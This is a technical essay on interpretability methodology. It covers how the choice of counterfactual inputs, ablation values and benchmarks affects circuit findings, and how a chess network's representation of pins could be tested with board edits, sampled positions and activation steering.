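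Distance is only part of the explanation, because using three new names also removes the repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues varied distance alone by gradually moving the patched activation of each of six heads from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

With three new names, each direction of patching missed different heads:

- **Noising** gave one name mover, L9H9, an effect of only 0.29, compared with 2.58 for denoising. It also moved four backup heads from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.
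- **Denoising** gave previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads effects near zero, because their output matters only when later heads also receive the right signals. Noising placed all nine of these heads in the top 26.

Swapping the names within the prompt made the noising and denoising rankings agree much better, but noising then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of them had ranked second when the counterfactual used three new names. Noising and denoising can therefore agree because the prompts share the computation the researcher wants to find.

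Interactions also make it risky to add up effects measured one head at a time. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) similarly finds that patching a single site generally can't determine how two heads interact. In 171 of the 185 sets of activations it examined, the mean squared difference between the predictions of rival hypotheses about an interaction was over ten times as large when both sites were changed as when only one was.

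### Circuits that look different but do the same job

Different inputs can also lead to different circuits without revealing different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

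The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture weighted by frequency. They used ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection between components if replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt barely changes the output. Three runs for each model and condition gave 75 circuits. The clean and corrupted prompts used words from the same band, so the experiment varied both prompts rather than the counterfactual alone. It still shows how much a circuit can change when the task stays the same.

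In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns show how much accuracy improves, on a scale from 0 to 1, when connections found in only one condition are added to those found in all five.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on that condition | Gain on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
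| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 39% of their connections, barely more than the 37% shared by two circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much on the others, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the smaller shared core.

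Many studies use a coarser test that keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 0.85. The coarser test therefore makes an incomplete circuit look nearly complete and hides which connections are missing.

To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models where ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

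The frequency results are less uniform than "same job" implies. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. When they repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

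They also suggest that the small remaining advantage on a circuit's own band comes from the replacement activations, since it nearly vanished with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. But these checks don't settle whether the advantage is real. Zero ablation left the larger models close to failure, with little advantage to measure. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than the 0.02 to 0.03 from patching in corrupted activations.

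### How much circuits vary when the kind of counterfactual stays fixed

As a useful baseline, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, using 1,000 examples and one fixed kind of corrupted input per task. For each example, they kept the top 10% of components as ranked by EAP-IG or RelP, two fast approximations to patching. A task's circuit contained every component kept for at least half of its examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons.

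Consistency is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's.

| Unit and method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

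Circuits made of whole components were consistent largely because many of the same MLP blocks appeared in every task. Of the 17 components shared by all six tasks in one Llama model, 14 were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were more specific to a task but varied greatly between examples.

Raw overlap between circuits is hard to interpret. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the method made more difference than the task. If changing the counterfactual produced a neuron circuit that shared few neurons with the original, this alone would be weak evidence for a new mechanism, because neuron circuits differ greatly even between examples with the same kind of counterfactual.

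The ablation value mattered less in this study. For component circuits, accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. But this check changed only how the circuits were tested, and they were still found with the original corrupted inputs.

### Why a benchmark fixes its counterfactuals

If two teams use different counterfactual inputs, a difference between their results may not reflect a difference between their methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore fix the counterfactuals for every example in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual for an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt contains a random name, the test becomes whether the model prefers the right name to a random one.

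To score a circuit C, the benchmark gives everything outside it the activations from the counterfactual input and measures how much of the network's original preference remains:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 3 for the full network, −3 with everything replaced and 1.5 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. A method's distance score averages |1 − f| over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

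The benchmark also tests methods that look for variables, using counterfactuals designed to tell those variables apart. One task tests whether a network adding 17 and 25 stores the carried 1. If it does, replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. A random second sum changes the carry only about half the time, so the benchmark adds pairs in which it always changes. On this task, DAS averaged 52% across layers in Llama-3.1 and 31% in Gemma-2, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues describe as chance.

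In a shared task based on the benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods' scores and removing unstable connections both worked well. One team found that the same connection could help in one sample of a task's data and hurt in another, and improved its circuits by keeping only connections whose effect had a consistent sign. The effects varied even though every team used the same pairs.

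The best submissions scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for the best existing methods and 0.75 for random circuits. That leaves little room for improvement in GPT-2, but good results there did not always hold in other models. A method that scores whole paths also got 0.02 in GPT-2, but it got 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random circuits got 0.72.

Fixed counterfactuals make these comparisons fair but leave some things untested. In the benchmark's science questions, some counterfactuals only reorder or relabel the answers. The question stays the same, so patching between the two versions can show how the model selects the right letter but may miss how it recalls the relevant fact. The benchmark's circuit scores also don't show whether a circuit found with one kind of counterfactual would still work with another.

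### Learning the replacement value

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, tries to avoid the choice of replacement value altogether. It replaces a component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm on average:

$$\Delta_i = \min_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x \mid a_i \leftarrow a))\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x))\big]$$

where L is the network's loss and a is the same constant for every input x.

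Suppose a component produces 4 on 90% of inputs and 14 on the rest, and the loss is the distance between the value passed on and the correct one. Replacing the activation with 0 gives an average loss of 5. Replacing it with the mean, 5, gives an average loss of 1.8, as does replacing it with a random draw from the component's usual values. The best constant is 4, which gives an average loss of 1.

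Optimal ablation therefore measures how much performance depends on the component's activation varying from input to input. It doesn't show which fact the variation carries, and the result depends on the dataset and the loss. A good constant can replace the activation and still supply anything that every prompt needs, such as a signal that a name should come next. Because the constant is trained on the output, it may put the network in an unusual internal state.

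Mueller, Geiger and colleagues used a version of this method to find circuits and compared it with mean ablation and their fixed counterfactuals. The first three rows below give the distance score, where lower is better. The last row gives the chance that the method ranks a real connection above a false one in a model trained to contain a known circuit.

| Test | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
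|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Circuits found with counterfactual activations score much better in GPT-2, but the distance score also uses counterfactual activations, which favors those circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues expected this bias. When they compared the circuits with a known answer instead, the other two methods did slightly better.

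### Artefacts of the inputs or parts of one mechanism

When two counterfactuals lead to different circuits, the difference may come from the search, or each counterfactual may expose a different part of the same mechanism. The evidence supports each explanation for different kinds of change.

The copying experiment supports the first. Word frequency doesn't change what the task requires, most of the variation between circuits also appeared between repeated runs, and the circuits largely worked on each other's inputs. Gaussian noise can cause a more serious artefact by disrupting the network, as with the duplicate-token head that appeared to harm performance.

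The IOI results favour the second. Removing the repeated name reveals heads that help detect repetition, whose roles Wang and colleagues had already identified using other methods. Replacing the first two names reveals the heads that copy names. The heads differ because the two changes affect the sentence differently. Similarly, one of Leela's attention heads mattered mainly for a particular kind of chess tactic.

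A direct test would keep the clean prompts fixed, find circuits several times with each kind of counterfactual, and test every circuit on every kind. If the differences are artefacts, circuits should overlap about as much between counterfactuals as between repeated runs, and each circuit should also work on the counterfactuals that weren't used to find it. If the counterfactuals expose different parts, a circuit should fail when the test changes a variable it doesn't carry, and combining the circuits should fix the failure. None of these studies ran the full test. It would also need to check combinations of heads, because parts that work separately can interfere when combined.

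## One chess hypothesis tested in three ways

One hypothesis is that a chess network uses the fact that a piece is pinned. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, calls a pin absolute when the piece can't move without exposing its own king to check. A researcher could test the hypothesis by making small edits to a board, using positions from legal games, or editing the network's activations.

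The following position is an illustration, and its move counts come from the rules of chess rather than from an experiment on a network. White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8. It is White's turn.

The knight is pinned because it stands between Black's rook and White's king. All eight knight moves leave the e-file, so they are illegal. White can only move the king, to d1, d2, e2, f1 or f2. None of these moves defends the knight, so Black takes it and can then force mate with king and rook. Without the pin, the knight could move to f6 and fork Black's king and rook, attacking both at once. White would then capture the rook and draw.

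### Four edits that unpin the knight

| Edit | White's legal moves | Does the rook attack the knight? | Is the fork on f6 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes | No |
| Remove the rook | None (the game is over) | No | No |
| Move the rook to d8 | 11 | No | No |
| Move White's king to f1 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Add a black pawn on e6 | 13 | No | Yes |

Removing the rook, which looks like the simplest edit, leaves king and knight against king. Neither side can give checkmate with those pieces, so the game is already a draw under the rules. A network's evaluation should rise from a loss to a draw even if the network does not represent pins, because Black has lost the only piece that could win.

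Moving the rook to d8 keeps the material the same and lets the knight make its eight moves. It also takes d1 and d2 away from the king, so the total is 11, not 13.

With the king on f1, the rook still attacks the knight, but the knight can now move away or fork. The king also has different squares available, and in a fuller position White could lose the right to castle.

Adding a pawn on e6 blocks the rook without moving the other four pieces, but it also gives Black more material and ends the attack on the knight.

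### Combining edits to isolate the pin

A pin on the e-file needs both the king and the rook on that file, so a researcher can move each piece separately and then both together. These are White's legal moves:

| White's king | Rook on e8 | Rook on d8 | Rook on b8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| f1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Let V(k, r) be the network's estimate of White's result with the king on k and the rook on r, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The interaction is

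$$I = V(\text{e1}, \text{e8}) - V(\text{e1}, \text{b8}) - V(\text{f1}, \text{e8}) + V(\text{f1}, \text{b8})$$

White loses on the first board and can draw on the other three, so the correct value of I is 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½. If a network ignores pins but subtracts one fixed amount whenever the king is on e1 and another whenever the rook attacks the knight, both amounts cancel and I is zero. Estimates near 0 can't fall much and estimates near 1 can't rise much, which can create an interaction by itself, so the researcher should also check the result in log odds.

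The result of the same calculation on the number of legal moves depends on the rook's new square. When the rook is moved to b8, the result is −8, exactly the number of moves the knight is missing. When it is moved to d8, the result is −6, because a rook on d8 restricts the king only when the king is on e1.

Even if there is an interaction, the network might be responding to the king and rook sharing a file, whatever stands between them, since only the first of the four boards has that alignment. Moving a black pawn can distinguish the pin from the alignment. With the king on e1 and the rook on e8, a pawn on e6 breaks the pin and a pawn on a6 leaves it in place, while the material and alignment stay the same. The researcher can then repeat the comparison with the king on f1 to measure the pawn's other effects, such as blocking the attack on the knight, and subtract them.

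Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* combines edits this way to study knight forks in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Litman started from positions where a knight attacks both the king and queen, then deleted the queen, moved the king out of the knight's reach, or did both. The table shows how often the knight move's score first jumped at the attention step of one particular layer.

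| What the knight attacks | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| King and queen | 92% |
| King only | 70% |
| Queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |

The interaction in the move's score was close to zero in most layers and reached about 1.5 logits at the end, so Litman concluded that the network mostly adds up the two attacks. A pin should give a different result, because the king or the rook alone on the file produces none of the pin's effect.

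Litman's edits had side effects too. Deleting the queen still left a check, and in one example the check was already mate. Moving the king was harder, because it needed a legal square where it did not defend the knight's landing square and would not be in check after the knight moved.

### Why White's turn gives a poor test

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess without searching ahead. The network takes a position in FEN and one move, divides the player's chance of winning into 128 equal ranges, or bins, and outputs a probability for each. A program runs the network on every legal move and plays the move with the highest expected value. The training data contained 15.3 billion legal moves scored by the chess engine Stockfish 16, and the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast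 games against people on Lichess.

This network suits board edits in some ways. Ruoss and colleagues write out every empty square, so the position always takes 77 tokens and adding a pawn doesn't shift the other tokens. FEN also leaves out earlier boards, which avoids the mismatched histories that Sandmann and colleagues had to handle in Leela.

But if the researcher uses the score of White's best move as V, the interaction can be −½ even when the network ignores pins. On the original board, the program scores only the five king moves, all of which lose the knight. With the king on f1, it also scores the fork. The best score is lower on the pinned board because the program left out the knight's moves.

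Checking the network's score for the illegal fork wouldn't help much. Training included no illegal moves, so the network was never trained to give them low scores.

The researcher can avoid this problem by going back one move. Put the rook on a8, make it Black's turn, and ask the network to score two of Black's moves:

| White's king | Rook moves to e8 | Rook moves to b8 |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Black wins | Draw |
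| f1 | Draw | Draw |

All four cases are legal, and the program doesn't give the network a list of White's replies. To score the move to e8 correctly, the network has to account for the knight being able to answer with a fork when the king is on f1 but not when it is on e1. Correct answers wouldn't show how the network does this. It might have an internal variable for pins, or it might work out separately whether each knight reply is possible.

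### Pinned and unpinned positions from legal games

Four-piece boards are a small part of chess, so a researcher would also want to know whether pins matter in ordinary positions. Ruoss and colleagues' dataset has about 530 million boards from human games. A program can find the absolute pins, as *ChessQA*'s does, and pair each pinned board with an unpinned one. All the boards are reachable because they come from real games.

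The pairs should have the same material, since a missing rook matters more than most pins. Matching on mobility, the number of legal moves, also seems sensible but can go wrong because a pin reduces mobility. An unpinned partner with the same count must be short of moves for some other reason. These boards have the same four pieces as the worked position, with Black's pieces unmoved, and White again has five legal moves:

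- White's king is on a1 and the knight is on h1, so both are stuck in corners.
- White's king is on e1 and the knight is on g1, so the rook is giving check.

If a network evaluates either board differently from the pinned one, the corners or the check could be the reason. A better count would include moves that are illegal only because they expose White's king. The pinned board would then have a count of 13, and its partners would be unpinned boards with 13 legal moves. The researcher could run the comparison both ways. Matching on actual legal moves tests whether a pin matters beyond the moves it removes, while matching on the larger count includes the effect of losing those moves.

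Even well-matched boards can differ in other ways. Pins need open lines, and a king on an open line is often in danger anyway. The pinned player may already have been losing. Strong players also avoid the most damaging pins, so the pins that occur in games may be milder than those a researcher would create by editing boards. Matching on more properties would help, but matching on the engine's evaluation would hide part of the pin's effect, because the pin affects that evaluation.

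The choice of positions can also change what a component seems to do. In the knight-fork experiments, removing one attention head made Maia-3 abandon the fork as its first choice in 62 of 100 positions. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* then tested other positions, many of them from Lichess games. Removing the head hardly changed the score of forks made by pawns (+0.10 logits), so it was not a general fork detector. For knight moves that were not forks, the effect depended on the type of move:

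| Knight move | Change in score without the head |
|---|---|
| Good, creates a threat | −0.67 |
| Good, creates no threat | −0.30 |
| Bad, creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, creates no threat | +0.78 |

In Litman's revised view, the head grades knight moves and mainly suppresses pointless ones. A study of pins that sampled only knights could lead to the same mistake. Including other pieces would also help separate being pinned from being unable to move. A white rook on e4 in the worked position would be pinned but could still move to six squares along the file, including e8, where it would capture the black rook.

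### Adding a pin direction to the network's activations

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests the latent version on the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. A linear probe identified pins from the network's activations much better than three baselines did. One baseline used bitboards, which are grids that mark where each type of piece stands, another used an untrained network, and the third used random labels.

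The bitboard baseline is the most useful of the three. A pin depends on a combination of pieces on one line, which a linear probe can't easily detect from separate piece locations. Beating this baseline suggests that the network has combined that information. But the alignment of a king with an enemy rook, bishop or queen is also a combination of locations, so the probe could partly be detecting this alignment rather than the pin.

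The study then patched the activations by shifting them along the pin direction by an average difference between classes. This changed the network's predicted values. The study also tested a "placebo" direction representing any geometric alignment between a king and an enemy sliding piece (a rook, bishop or queen). At the same magnitude, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction, although the two directions were nearly orthogonal.

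Overlap between the two directions can't easily explain this, because pushing the activation along one barely moves it along the other. The placebo effect is large, so the size of the pin effect is weak evidence that pins are special to the network.

This result doesn't show that the network ignores pins. Alignment is a real danger in chess, so a good network should respond to it, whereas a placebo is supposed to have no effect. Pushing the activations equally far along both directions may also be an unfair comparison. If activations normally vary by 2 along one direction and by 8 along the other, a push of 8 is extreme for the first and ordinary for the second. The more informative comparison is whether pushing along each direction changes the scores of the same moves as making the corresponding change on the board.

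Random directions would have been an easier test to pass. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used mean differences to change the behaviour of language models and compared them with three stricter kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length
- directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels
- directions that disrupted the output equally on unrelated prompts

The intended directions had an average effect of 0.124, and all three controls stayed close to zero. None of these controls represents a related concept, so a pin direction could have a larger effect than all three and still have a smaller effect than an alignment direction. A single random direction may also have an effect of its own, which could make a valid direction fail the comparison. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of a category labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage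 points.

The pin study also scored every legal move to see whether the patch changed the network's recommended move. It rarely did, although the patch often moved the predicted value into a different bin, which counts as a flip. Each of the 128 bins covers only about 0.8 percentage points, so a change from 50.7% to 50.9% is enough. A patch can also lower every move's value without changing their order. If three moves score 62%, 58% and 40%, and the patch takes 10 points from each, the first move is still the best.

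If the patch rarely changes the recommended move, that is evidence against a strong effect on play. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a real pin changes the best move, which the researcher could measure by unpinning the piece on the board and comparing Stockfish's best moves before and after. The patch is still at a disadvantage when the pinned piece belongs to the player about to move. In the worked position, no edit to the activations can make the network recommend the fork, because the program never scores that move. Pins on the opponent's pieces avoid this problem, because the program can score the same moves with and without the patch.

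The probe and the patch also worked best at different layers, both in the large network and in a 9-million-parameter version. As with the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the network may use the information before it becomes easiest for the probe to read. The patch and the probe may also measure different things.

### Which results would favour real use of the pin

The edited boards alone could show that a network's evaluation depends on the pin and not just on where the king and rook stand, but not that the network has an internal variable for pins. The result might also apply only to simple endgames. Sampled positions could show that the network evaluates pinned boards differently in ordinary play, but something that accompanies pins might be responsible. The latent study supports the claim that pins are readable from the activations and that pushing along the pin direction changes predicted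 values, but it doesn't establish whether the network normally uses that direction.

The combination of results would be more informative:

| Edited boards | Sampled boards | Pin direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin changes the evaluation | Same change | Reproduces the change move by move | The network uses a representation of the pin |
| Pin changes the evaluation | Same change | Little effect, or a different one | The network handles pins in another way, or the direction is wrong |
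| No effect from the pin itself | Pinned boards score differently | Any effect | The network responds to something that accompanies pins |
| No effect from the pin itself | No difference | Large effect | The patch uses a pathway that real pins don't activate |

For the first row, the change should disappear when a pawn blocks the line and should also occur with pinned bishops, rooks and queens. The alignment and pin directions should change the scores in different patterns.

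The researcher should also remove the pin information from a naturally pinned board by replacing only the component along the pin direction with its value from the matching unpinned board. This should move the scores towards those of the unpinned board. The same replacement between two boards that differ in alignment but not in the pin should have little effect. If these effects remained when later neurons were clamped to their usual range, a hidden pathway would be a less likely explanation.
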